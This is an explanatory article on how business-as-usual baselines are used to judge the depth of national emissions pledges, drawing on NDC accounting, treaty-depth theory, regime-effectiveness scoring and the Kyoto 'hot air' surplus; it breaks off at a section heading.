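# Business-as-usual baselines for measuring the ambition of emissions pledges

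## How emissions pledges are written and what a baseline is

An emissions pledge is a government's promise to hold its country's greenhouse gas emissions to a certain level by a certain date. A business-as-usual (BAU) baseline is an estimate of what those emissions would be if the government had made no pledge. Analysts compare the two because the target alone does not show how much the government has to do. A country whose heavy industry has just collapsed can promise to cut emissions to 30% below an earlier year's level and succeed without passing any new laws, while a country with a fast-growing economy may need expensive policies just to keep its emissions flat.

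Analysts use the term "counterfactual" for what would have happened without the pledge. Nobody can observe it, because the government did make the pledge, so every baseline is an estimate of it. Much of the dispute over climate pledges is about who made the estimate and what they put into it.

### From Kyoto's budgets to the Paris pledges

The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997, set emissions budgets for industrialised countries only. Each country had a base year, usually 1990, and a target expressed as a percentage of that year's emissions: 92% for the European Community, 94% for Japan, 100% for Russia and 108% for Australia. Its budget for the five years from 2008 to 2012 was its base-year emissions multiplied by this percentage and then by five. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes (Mt) in its base year and had a 92% target could therefore emit 460 Mt over the period, divided among the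 years however it chose. The budget was issued as assigned amount units (AAUs), each allowing the country to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Countries with spare allowances could sell them to countries that were short. The calculation used only past emissions and needed no forecast. Where an economy had shrunk since its base year, this method produced surplus allowances, known as "hot air".

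The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated percentages with pledges that each government writes for itself. Governments send these pledges, called nationally determined contributions (NDCs), to the secretariat of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). According to ISIpedia, an online encyclopedia of climate impacts, the change was needed to get everyone to sign, because dividing the world's remaining emissions among countries would have meant settling arguments about historical responsibility, wealth and population. Negotiators instead let each government decide what was feasible and fair, and choose the format of its pledge. The remaining obligations are mostly procedural. According to the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), a country must submit a new NDC every five years, and each one must go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest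 possible ambition". The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the climate conference of November 2026, put the number of parties with a new NDC at 163.

### The forms a target takes

Because governments choose the format, somebody has to convert the results into tonnes before anyone can add them up or compare them. Günther, Gütschow and Jeffery, in *NDCmitiQ v1.0.0*, described a software tool that does this. The main forms it has to deal with are these:

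| Form of target | Example | What the conversion into tonnes needs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | 500 Mt in 2030 | Nothing more |
| Cut from a base year | 20% below 2010 emissions | The record of 2010 emissions |
| Cut from BAU | 20% below BAU emissions in 2030 | A forecast of 2030 emissions |
| Intensity target | 40% less per unit of economic output than in 2005 | 2005 emissions and output, and a forecast of output |
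| Peak year | Emissions peak around 2030 | A forecast of how high the peak will be |

Most of the arithmetic fits in one line:

target emissions = (1 − r) × C + U

Here r is the promised cut, C is the reference-year emissions from the sectors and gases that the pledge covers, and U is what the rest of the economy will emit in the target year. Because of U, even a base-year target can need some forecasting if it covers only part of a country's emissions. Suppose a country emitted 100 Mt in its base year and promises a 20% cut in the 80 Mt that its pledge covers. Covered emissions must fall to 64 Mt. If uncovered emissions meanwhile grow from 20 Mt to 30 Mt, the national total is 94 Mt, only 6% below the base year. Günther and colleagues estimated that the NDCs in force in April 2020, leaving out the United States, covered the sources of 77% of the world's 2017 emissions.

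For a BAU target, C is a forecast, because the reference year and the target year are the same. Some governments publish this forecast in the NDC, which makes the pledge equivalent to an absolute target. For example, "20% below a BAU of 180 Mt" means 144 Mt, even if 180 Mt was a poor forecast. In the 2020 set, only seven countries had stated an absolute level as their main target, but Günther and colleagues found enough numbers in the NDCs to calculate one for 98. The absolute level shows how many tonnes a BAU pledge allows, but whether meeting it requires any effort depends entirely on whether the BAU forecast was reasonable.

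The emissions allowed under an intensity target depend on economic growth. A government that promises to halve emissions per unit of output, starting from 100 Mt, may emit 100 Mt if the economy doubles and 150 Mt if it triples. China's 2016 NDC promised to cut carbon dioxide per unit of output by 60–65% between 2005 and 2030, and India's promised to cut emissions intensity by 33–35%. According to ISIpedia, because these two countries are so large, guesses about their growth add substantially to the uncertainty in total world emissions. The Chinese NDC also named a peak year, around 2030, but not the level at which emissions would peak.

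A pledge's wording can leave its baseline unclear. ISIpedia gives the example of the Bahamas' 2016 NDC, which sets a 2030 target of 30% below BAU on one page and 30% below 2010 levels on another. These targets differ unless the government expected BAU emissions in 2030 to be the same as in 2010. The analysts used the BAU target.

Targets have become easier to read since the first round of pledges. The UNFCCC's *Approach and methods for estimating emission levels* (2022) recorded substantially fewer intensity targets, and fewer cuts from unquantified baselines, than in that round. But the International Energy Agency found in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) that most emerging and developing economies still pledge cuts against a baseline of faster growth. Nigeria is an exception, having dropped its baseline, and now promises emissions 32.2%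 below the 2018 level by 2035.

Many NDCs also contain two targets. The unconditional one is what the country promises to do with its own means, and the conditional one depends on support or other conditions. The gap between them can be large. In September 2026 the Philippines promised to cut its emissions over the years 2025 to 2035 by 75% relative to BAU, and Enerdata (2026), an energy research company, reported that 68 of those percentage points depend on international support. In the government's BAU, emissions almost triple over the same decade. If the unconditional 7% cut applied evenly to every year, emissions in 2035 could still be more than two and a half times their 2025 level. The UNFCCC's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2024) estimated that global emissions in 2030 would be 5.9% below the 2019 level if countries carried out everything in their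 NDCs, and 0.8% above it if they carried out only the unconditional parts.

### What goes into a baseline

*Accounting for Nationally Determined Contributions*, a handbook for governments (Blank, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), uses solar panels to explain why a baseline is hard to determine. In its example, a government launches a programme to promote panels that people are already buying. Officials can count the panels installed afterwards, but they can only assume how many would have been installed without the programme.

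Two baselines called "business as usual" can include very different policies. A no-policy baseline leaves out climate policies adopted after a stated date, while a current-policies projection includes only the policies already adopted. If a country has been building wind farms for ten years under a subsidy law, a no-policy baseline dated before that law may be far higher than a current-policies projection, making any pledge look far more impressive. Blank and colleagues recommend that governments name the cut-off date or, where a policy spans that date, split the policy by quantity. For example, the first 100,000 solar panels under an older programme might count as part of the baseline, and every later one as effort towards the pledge.

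In November 2025, the UNFCCC secretariat's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) compared pledges with a baseline close to the no-policy kind. It projected that global emissions in 2035 would be about 12% below the 2019 level under the pledges of the time, compared with a rise of 20–48% in projections from before the Paris Agreement. The latter range came from the three highest scenarios in the standard set, which had little or no climate policy. The gap between the two figures does not measure the effect of the pledges, because it includes everything that has changed since those scenarios, such as cheaper solar power and policies that governments would have adopted anyway.

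Current-policies projections can also mislead, because they may include policies adopted to meet the pledge. Suppose a government makes a pledge and then passes a carbon tax to keep it. The next year's projection includes the tax and comes close to the target, so the pledge looks as if it required nothing. A projection used to estimate emissions without the pledge must include only policies that were already in place when the government made it, or were already planned regardless of it.

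A baseline can be frozen, meaning it is fixed on a stated date and never revised, or it can be updated as growth, population and fuel prices turn out differently from the forecast, which they will. Blank and colleagues cite a typical error of 1.6 percentage points in official forecasts of economic output only two years ahead, while most NDC baselines look 10 to 15 years ahead. They give the example of a baseline that assumes growth of 5% a year. If the economy grows more slowly, emissions will be lower, and with a frozen baseline the government can count that difference toward its pledged cut without having done anything to achieve it. Updating the baseline prevents this, but then nobody knows in advance how many tonnes the pledge allows.

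Updating a baseline also makes it hard to compare a country's new pledge with its old one. Angola promised in 2021 to cut emissions unconditionally to 21% below BAU by 2030, and its new NDC promises only 5% below BAU by 2035. But Angola had also revised its emissions records and its reference scenario, and Enerdata judged that the smaller percentages should amount to a larger cut in tonnes. The UNFCCC found that 84% of the parties that had submitted new or updated NDCs by September 2024 had also changed their targets' reference point, BAU scenario or both.

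### Change, sufficiency and fairness

People who call a pledge "ambitious" may mean that it is deep, adequate or fair. A deep pledge requires the government to depart from the counterfactual. An adequate pledge goes a long way towards what is needed to meet a stated goal, such as limiting global warming to 1.5°C. A fair pledge commits the country to contributing the share it owes under some principle of equity. Only depth requires a BAU baseline. Assessing adequacy requires a goal and a pathway to it, and assessing fairness requires a moral principle that can be converted into tonnes of emissions.

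The adequacy of pledges is easiest to judge for the world as a whole. Carbon Brief (2026), in *UNEP*, summarised the UN Environment Programme's latest yearly comparison of pledges with goals. Global emissions would need to fall 45% by 2035 for warming to exceed 1.5°C by as little as possible and then come back down. The pledges, if governments kept all of them, would cut emissions by 11–15% from the 2025 level. Another UN report from the same month found a much larger gap. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), it compared a fall of 6% by 2035 with a needed fall of roughly 60% from the 2019 level. Both reports find a wide shortfall, but they disagree on its size because they count from different years and use different pathways. Neither comparison shows whether any particular government has promised more than it would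 have done anyway.

### One pledge, several verdicts

In a hypothetical example, a country emitted 100 Mt in its base year and emits 120 Mt today. Its government forecasts emissions of 180 Mt in the target year under BAU and pledges to emit 20% less than that, or 144 Mt. Shortly before the pledge, an independent institute published a current-policies projection of 140 Mt for the same year. On a cost-effective pathway, where the world meets its temperature goal by cutting emissions wherever that is cheapest, the country would emit 110 Mt. Under one principle of equity, its fair share is 150 Mt.

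| Yardstick | Mt | The pledge of 144 Mt is |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | 100 | 44% above |
| Today's emissions | 120 | 20% above |
| Government's BAU | 180 | 36 Mt below |
| Independent current-policies projection | 140 | 4 Mt above |
| Cost-effective pathway | 110 | 34 Mt above |
| Fair share | 150 | 6 Mt below |

The minister can truthfully announce a cut of 36 Mt against the government's own baseline. Against the institute's projection, the country can keep its pledge with no new policy and have 4 Mt to spare. The two forecasts are 40 Mt apart, which is more than the whole announced cut, so any judgment of the pledge's depth depends on which forecast is more credible. Deciding that requires comparing the growth rates they assume and the power stations each forecaster expects to be built. The 4 Mt margin is under 3% of the institute's projection and well within the error of any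 such forecast. If emissions without the pledge would really have reached 155 Mt, the pledge requires a cut of 11 Mt. It is therefore defensible to say that the pledge requires little or no cut, but not that its depth is exactly minus 4 Mt.

The pledge clearly fails the adequacy test, by 34 Mt, but narrowly passes the fairness test, by 6 Mt. Both results can hold because, if the country is poor and has emitted little in the past, a principle based on wealth or historical responsibility will allow it more emissions than the cheapest global pathway does. On this principle, other countries ought to pay for the 40 Mt of cuts, from 150 to 110 Mt, that the world needs to happen inside this country. A different principle would give a different fair share, and the pledge could then fail, since its margin is only 6 Mt. A rich country could show the reverse pattern. If it is heading for 90 Mt and pledges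 60 Mt, the cut is deep, but the pledge is still 40 Mt above a fair share of 20 Mt.

The number an analyst uses for each country also affects the global total. The Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), for instance, uses a country's projected emissions in its targets scenario if the country's target is above them, which here would mean 140 Mt instead of 144 Mt.

Small changes in the pledge can reverse these results. Suppose the government adds a conditional target of 40% below BAU if it receives foreign finance. That allows 108 Mt, well below the independent projection and just under the cost-effective pathway, so the pledge is adequate if the finance arrives but requires almost no effort if it doesn't. Or suppose that five years later the government submits a new NDC for the same target year, raising the cut from 20% to 25% below BAU and revising the BAU from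 180 to 200 Mt. The higher percentage seems to satisfy the rule that each pledge must go further than the last, but the new target is 150 Mt, 6 Mt higher than the old one.

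## Theory: an agreement's depth as the change it requires

By the early 1990s, a group of political scientists and international lawyers had concluded that governments generally keep their treaties, even though other governments rarely punish them for violations. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted both findings but thought the group had drawn the wrong lesson from them. If governments mostly sign treaties that require little change, they will comply with or without enforcement, and their good record is no evidence that they would keep a treaty that required more.

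### The orchestra and the treaty

Downs and colleagues explain the problem with a story about a school board member who wants to spend less on music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where budget cuts have reduced rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras choose what they play, and those with fewer rehearsals may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier. A count of mistakes that ignores the difficulty of the music can't show the effect of the cuts.

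Governments choose their treaties too, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) gives the example of the whaling treaties, which had nearly perfect compliance on paper because, for most of their history, they set total quotas at roughly the number of whales the industry wanted to catch. Compliance can also be accidental. When the former Soviet economies collapsed, pollution fell so far that these countries met the terms of many environmental treaties without their governments doing anything. The selection problem is worse under the Paris Agreement, where each government decides how demanding its own pledge will be.

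Downs and colleagues would ideally measure an agreement's depth by how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation it captures, but an ideal treaty is hard to identify. They instead define depth as the extent to which an agreement "requires states to depart from what they would have done in its absence". The change an agreement requires may differ from the change that follows. A treaty that requires emissions to be 30% below what they would have been without it is deep even if every government ignores it.

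Where no trustworthy estimate of the counterfactual exists, they allow either the situation when governments signed or a continuation of the earlier trend as a substitute. They call both crude, and the two can give opposite answers. The hypothetical country from the previous section emits 120 Mt today and pledges 144 Mt in the target year. If today's level is the counterfactual, the pledge requires no cut, since it allows emissions to rise by 24 Mt. If emissions have been growing by 3% a year and the target year is ten years away, the trend leads to 161 Mt and the pledge requires a cut of 17 Mt from that level. With growth of 2% a year, the trend leads to 146 Mt and the required cut is 2 Mt.

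Neither substitute works well when a country changes abruptly. The START agreements cut American and Soviet missiles and bombers by about 30% and nuclear warheads by 40%, which looks deep by either measure. Downs and colleagues hesitated to count them as deep because the baseline described a political system that no longer existed. That is a good reason, but it also suited their argument, because the agreements had no enforcement provisions and counting them as deep would have weakened it. Russia's Kyoto target, set against 1990 emissions, raises the same question of when an analyst may discard an outdated baseline.

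### Why deeper agreements are harder to keep

Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading countries to show how depth and enforcement are connected. Acting alone, each country would set a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain even more by raising its own tariff while the other's stays low. The only thing that deters cheating is the threat that the other country will go back to its high tariff for some number of periods. The treaty holds if

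one-time gain from cheating ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × benefit of the treaty per period

Here T is the number of periods of punishment, and δ is the discount factor, the value today of a benefit of 1 in the next period. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5%. The sum in brackets is then 1.85 for two periods of punishment and 19 for punishment that never ends.

In this model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment to hold. Deeper treaties need much longer punishment, because doubling the cut roughly quadruples the gain from cheating, while the benefit of the treaty grows more slowly. Even endless punishment supports no cut larger than 37.19%, which would leave tariffs at about 63%. That limit depends on the model's particular numbers and doesn't apply to emissions. More generally, if governments can gain by cheating, a deeper agreement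 needs a stronger deterrent. A government that cheats must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained, though the punishment doesn't have to match the offence.

Governments face no formal penalty for missing a Paris target, so the model gives a reason to expect shallow pledges. It doesn't rule out deep ones, because a government may have its own reasons to cut emissions.

### The case against enforcement

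Downs and colleagues called their opponents the "managerial school". Its members included the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes and the political scientist Oran Young. They argued that governments usually don't break treaties on purpose. The wording may be ambiguous, officials may lack the means to carry the treaty out, or the economy may change in ways nobody could control. Punishment fixes none of these problems. It is also hard to use, because only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, and a government that retaliates may start a long feud or lose an ally it will need later. The school instead recommends better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each country is doing. Openness can deter even deliberate cheats, who have less to gain from a violation that others are likely to discover.

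A defender of this school can add that shallow treaties may grow deeper, which an assessment made at signing would miss. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Swanson and Mason (2002) recount in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* that it first required a 50% cut in five CFCs by 1999. Later amendments covered more substances and required developed countries to stop producing those five by 1996. Governments also set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, with $240 million in 1991 and another $500 million in 1994.

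Downs and colleagues concede that compliance is high and strong enforcement is rare. They accept that their argument "fizzles" if few important treaties resemble their tariff game, and that this is difficult to check because governments' true preferences are hard to observe. They also grant that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

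Their evidence for enforcement comes from agreements that became stricter over time. Under the old world trade rules, a country could veto a ruling against itself. When governments agreed to deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Oil pollution from tankers is a harder case for their argument, because the managerial school regarded it as one of its successes. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge, but ships discharged three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks, and nearly all owners complied, despite the cost. The new rule was easier to monitor, as the school would recommend, but ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

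Given the selection argument, the fact that governments comply without enforcement doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary. The argument doesn't prove that deep agreements always need enforcement, and the evidence for that claim is a small number of cases chosen as counterexamples. Anyone judging emissions pledges needs only the first point. As Raustiala points out, poor compliance also doesn't necessarily mean that a treaty is ineffective. A government that promises to go 40 Mt below the counterfactual and manages only 30 Mt has broken its pledge, but it has gone further below the counterfactual than a government that promised no reduction and made none.

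### Scoring what an agreement achieved

Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, added a second benchmark to the counterfactual. This is the collective optimum, the level of emissions that would be best for all the affected countries taken together. Their score, part of an approach that researchers call the "Oslo-Potsdam solution", is the share of the possible improvement that the agreement achieved:

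score = (no-agreement level − actual level) / (no-agreement level − collective optimum)

Suppose emissions would have been 140 Mt without an agreement, are 120 Mt with it, and would be 90 Mt at the collective optimum. The agreement has achieved 20 Mt of a possible 50 Mt, for a score of 0.4. But the 140 Mt is an estimate. If another analyst estimates 130 Mt, the agreement has achieved 10 Mt of a possible 40 Mt and the score is 0.25, so lowering the estimate by 7% lowers the score by more than a third. The score also differs from depth, which is the change an agreement requires, because it uses actual emissions after the agreement.

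Helm and Sprinz applied their score to two European treaties on acid rain. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993, and the Sofia Protocol of 1988 required them to keep nitrogen oxide emissions in 1994 at or below the 1987 level. For sulphur, teams in ten countries asked experts from government, environmental groups and universities what would have happened without international cooperation. Helm and Sprinz averaged these answers with those of one long-standing expert, who covered every country and was the only source for nitrogen oxides.

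Helm and Sprinz then derived the optimum from these estimates. They assumed that a government acting alone cuts emissions until removing one more tonne would cost more than the damage that tonne does at home. Economists call the result a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no country can do better by changing only its own policy. Helm and Sprinz inferred how much a government cared about damage from the cut it would have made alone. They could then calculate the cuts that would minimise total costs if every government also counted the damage its pollution does abroad.

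| Pollutant | Cut expected without cooperation | Actual cut | Optimal cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 41% | 49% | 62% | 0.39 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 11% | 14% | 21% | 0.31 |

These scores assume that damage rises with the square of the excess pollution. If damage instead rises in proportion to the excess, the optimal cuts are larger and the scores fall to 0.24 and 0.11. The optimum also depends on the experts' estimates, so an error in those estimates changes both benchmarks.

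The sulphur figures also provide a check on the treaty's depth. In 19 of the 25 countries, the estimated cut without cooperation was already 30% or more, so the Helsinki target would have required no further cuts from them. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) likewise reports that most signatories had met the target, or were well on their way, when they adopted the treaty. Yet emissions across the region fell by 8 percentage points more than the experts expected. Cooperation may have influenced governments in ways the written target didn't capture, or the experts may have underestimated what would have happened anyway.

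In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal answered several objections that Oran Young had raised to the score. Young argued that a game may have more than one Nash equilibrium, which leaves the counterfactual undefined. He also argued that the method exaggerates what an agreement achieves, because it assumes no coordination at all without the agreement, and that it neglects population, technology and economic change. His other objections were that people disagree about what the collective optimum is, and that an agreement that does more harm than good could score highly if the score ignores side effects.

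The sulphur results for the former Yugoslavia illustrate the neglected causes. The estimated cut without cooperation was zero, but emissions fell by 54%, so the country received the highest possible score. By 1993 it had broken up and was at war, which is a far more likely reason for the fall than the acid rain treaty.

Hovi and colleagues accepted that there can be several equilibria and that no game captures every cause. They rejected the charge that the estimates assumed no coordination, because the experts knew how far countries were already cooperating. Young had suggested starting from conditions before the agreement and tracing how much of the later change it caused. They replied that those conditions are a poor counterfactual on their own because they leave out changes that would have happened without the agreement, a limitation Young recognised.

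The best defence of these estimates is that they can be wrong and still support comparisons. If the errors are about the same size before and after a change in an agreement's rules, a researcher can still tell whether the change helped. This is useful for studying how agreements develop or for comparing many of them, but it is little use for judging a single pledge, because there is no second estimate whose error could offset the first.

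Young replied in *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003) that the revised method still hadn't fixed either benchmark, and he was not persuaded that a faulty measure is better than none. In *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003), Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal called the score imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. They added that most alternatives show only whether an agreement made a difference, not how far it solved the problem.

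### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

Economists had another reason to expect shallow treaties. A country that stays out of an environmental agreement still benefits from other countries' cuts, so governments will tend to join only if the terms already suit them. An agreement with many members may therefore require little more than what each would have done alone.

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this idea on the CFC cuts of the late 1980s. If each country protects the ozone layer purely for its own benefit, theory predicts that cuts will rise almost in proportion to national income. They found this pattern after allowing for differences in political and civil freedoms and, less clearly, in latitude. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with countries acting alone. In an earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal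 Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), they had suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". The same procedures can give a different result, as they did for the Helsinki Protocol.

Some simpler evidence supported the same conclusion. According to Swanson and Mason, countries that had not ratified the Montreal Protocol by 1989 had cut their emissions by an average of 41% since 1986. But they thought the treaty itself explained much of this drop. Developing countries qualified for later deadlines and financial help only if they used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person, so they had a reason to cut before joining. If that is right, emissions in the years just before ratification already include some of the treaty's effect and can't serve as a no-treaty baseline.

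Swanson and Mason also projected CFC production as far ahead as 2050. Using data on 29 countries from 1976 to 1988, they estimated that production grew with income up to about $16,000 per person, in 1986 dollars, and then declined. From this pattern, they projected that without the treaty, production in 2050 would have been 2.3 to 2.8 times its 1988 level, with most of it in the poorest countries. Under the treaty, production was to end everywhere by 2010.

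So the first cuts could have been shallow and the eventual ban very deep. But the projection is rough. It extrapolates 13 years of behaviour over the following six decades and assumes that governments would have responded only to income, regardless of what scientists learned about the ozone layer or chemists learned about substitutes.

The data behind the original test were also weak. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that Murdoch and Sandler had relied largely on imputed emissions, which are estimates used in place of missing figures. These estimates showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the United Nations, and the estimation method appeared to have created the link with income. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the reported data, the positive, linear relationship disappeared.

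In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, Murdoch and Sandler replied that their data were the information policymakers had at the time, and that stockpiles might distort the UN figures for major producers. The concern about stockpiles is fair, but the first point is less convincing, because what governments believed about emissions is not evidence of how much they cut them. Wagner's result removes support for the claim that countries would have made the early cuts on their own, but it doesn't show that the treaty caused those cuts.

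Analysts have good theoretical reasons not to treat a kept pledge as proof of effort, and to expect shallow pledges where the consequences of breaking one are minor. But they can't tell from theory how deep a particular pledge is, because that depends on how the country's emissions would have changed without it. Helm and Sprinz estimate that without any cooperation, Austria would have cut its sulphur emissions by 80%, while Greece's would have risen by 30%. The same target of a 30% cut would therefore have required no change from Austria but a large one from Greece.

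## Kyoto's accounts: surplus allowances and the "hot air" dispute

At Kyoto in 1997, Russia and Ukraine agreed to keep their average emissions in 2008–2012 at or below the 1990 level. Their emissions had already fallen so far that both governments could expect to meet these targets without doing anything, and they would be free to sell their spare allowances. Analysts estimated this surplus in advance and could check their estimates afterwards, so the episode tests how well a baseline can reveal an undemanding target. It also shows what happens when governments can trade slack, the gap between a target and the lower emissions expected anyway.

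### How the surplus arose

Soviet industry was still producing heavily in 1990, and the Soviet Union broke up the following year. *The Kyoto Protocol* (Paltsev, 2000) reports that carbon emissions in the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe fell by 34% between 1990 and 1997, but the Kyoto budgets took no account of this fall. Russia emitted about 650 million tonnes of carbon (MtC) from fossil fuels in 1990, so a target of 100% of that level gave it 3,250 MtC for the five-year commitment period. If it emitted 475 MtC a year, it would use 2,375 MtC and have 875 MtC left over. It could sell these surplus allowances or carry them over to the next commitment period.

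Aldrich and Koerner (2012), in *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades*, report that Russian officials and foreign negotiators knew Russia would have surplus allowances, and that its decision to ratify depended on the choice of 1990 as the base year. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania improved their positions by choosing earlier base years, when their emissions had been 15–17% higher than in 1990. Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001), in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*, calculated that for eastern Europe as a whole, the earlier base years turned a 7% cut from the 1990 level into permission to emit 3.3% above it.

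Paltsev could not find out who coined the phrase "hot air". Before Kyoto, it had referred to credit for the carbon that forests and soils absorb. Victor and colleagues preferred "carbon surplus" and attributed the term "hot air" to people hostile to the allocation.

### A forecast and its result

Victor and colleagues estimated the surplus from six scenarios of the world's energy system, which projected carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels for the former Soviet Union as a whole. They assigned 63% of these emissions to Russia and 17% to Ukraine, their 1990 shares, and compared the results with the Kyoto budgets. Their figures are in tonnes of carbon, and multiplying by 3.67 converts them to tonnes of carbon dioxide, the unit that Kyoto allowances use. The table gives the surplus for 2008–2012, with the last column in billions of tonnes (Gt).

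| Scenario | Russia (MtC) | Ukraine (MtC) | Both (MtC) | Both (Gt of carbon dioxide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, mostly coal | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0.04 |
| Fast growth, mostly oil and gas | 102 | 28 | 130 | 0.5 |
| Fast growth, shift to nuclear and renewables | 367 | 101 | 468 | 1.7 |
| Moderate growth (the central scenario) | 877 | 241 | 1,117 | 4.1 |
| Green policies, nuclear phased out | 532 | 146 | 677 | 2.5 |
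| Green policies, new types of reactor | 552 | 152 | 703 | 2.6 |

Every scenario has surplus allowances, but the largest surplus is more than 90 times the smallest. The central scenario, which expert reviewers thought most likely, has the largest surplus despite including no new climate policy. Victor and colleagues attribute this to the continued weakness of the former Soviet economies. The two green scenarios have smaller surpluses, even though they include a rising carbon tax.

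In the central estimate, the surplus was worth $22 billion to $170 billion at prices of $20 to $150 per tonne of carbon (about $5.50 to $41 per tonne of carbon dioxide). That is $4 billion to $34 billion a year, when Russia was earning about $10 billion a year from natural gas exports.

The surplus turned out to be much larger. *Doha on AAUs*, a newsletter from the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, cites 2012 estimates by the research firm Point Carbon of 5.8 Gt for Russia and 2.6 Gt for Ukraine, or 8.4 Gt together. The forecast of 1,117 MtC is less than a seventh of that, mostly because it is measured in tonnes of carbon and covers only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. In tonnes of carbon dioxide, the forecast is 4.1 Gt. Kyoto allowances also cover methane and other gases, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels made up only 79% of Russia's 1990 emissions. If the other gases fell in proportion,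 and Ukraine's mix was similar, the forecast for all gases comes to about 5.2 Gt. Point Carbon's figure is about 60% higher than that, and higher than any of the six scenarios converted the same way.

Part of the error was visible before the financial crisis of 2008. The central scenario puts Russian emissions in 2008–2012 at an average of 27% below the 1990 level. *The Dead Souls* (Korppoo and Spencer, 2009) reports that they were 34% below it in 2007, and that Russian output then fell by about 10% in the first five months of 2009. The six scenarios were accurate enough to judge whether Russia's target required any effort, but an estimate based on them of how many spare allowances the carbon market would have to absorb would have been badly wrong.

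Counting all countries, the surplus came to about 13 billion allowances, which Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Menace* compares with almost three years of the European Union's emissions. Den Elzen, Roelfsema and Slingerland of the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had projected the same total in *Too hot to handle?* (2009), with 7.2 Gt held by Russia, 3.1 Gt by Ukraine and Belarus, and 2.8 Gt by central Europe. Point Carbon's estimates had smaller shares for Russia and Ukraine, and also gave half a billion allowances each to Germany and the United Kingdom. Because the United Kingdom had a surplus too, the collapse of the Soviet economy can't explain all 13 billion.

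### How much of it came from collapse?

In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) examined the final accounts of the 36 countries that had taken part fully. Only nine emitted more than their targets allowed, and all 36 complied once they had traded allowances and credits. Together, they emitted 2.4 Gt a year less than their targets permitted, but Shishlov and colleagues estimated that 2.2 Gt of this was hot air. Meeting targets is also weak evidence of effort if governments choose targets they expect to meet.

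*Ex-Post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) counted the whole fall in the former communist countries' emissions between the base year and 1997 as hot air, because it happened before the Protocol existed. If negotiators had deducted this amount from the emissions budgets, the 36 countries would have had to cut their emissions by 22.5% from the base year instead of 4%. They would have missed that target by only 32 Mt, before counting forests or credits from developing countries.

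This method usefully separates the early collapse from everything later, but it freezes the baseline at 1997, using the situation at signing in place of a counterfactual. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom called this substitute crude. If emissions would otherwise have recovered along with the economy, later changes that kept them down caused some of the gap in 2012.

By 2010, industrial output in the former communist countries was only 15% below its 1990 level, but direct emissions from industry were 45% below. Morel and Shishlov attribute roughly 70% of this fall in emissions to lower emissions per unit of output, and the rest to lower output. They could not tell whether factories had become more efficient, switched to cleaner fuels or given way to lighter industries. None of these changes requires a climate policy, since a firm that starts paying market prices for fuel has a reason to waste less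 of it. So economic collapse doesn't fully explain a surplus that lasted until 2012, but the evidence doesn't show that climate policy produced it either.

The 0.2 Gt a year left after subtracting hot air is no better as a measure of policy. The financial crisis reduced emissions in developed countries, including the United States and Canada, by 1.5 Gt a year between 2007 and 2009, about two-thirds the size of the hot air. Shishlov and colleagues did not try to quantify the effect of national policies. Statistical comparisons between countries are better suited to testing whether the Kyoto targets themselves reduced emissions.

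Morel and Shishlov recalculated Kyoto's accounts as if the United States and Canada had taken part. The countries would have met their collective target without any cuts beyond those that actually occurred, but if the hot air is excluded, they would have fallen short by about 1.2 Gt a year, or 6.4% of their base-year emissions. A few generous targets therefore created enough surplus allowances to remove the shortage that would have forced further cuts.

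### The quarrel over selling it

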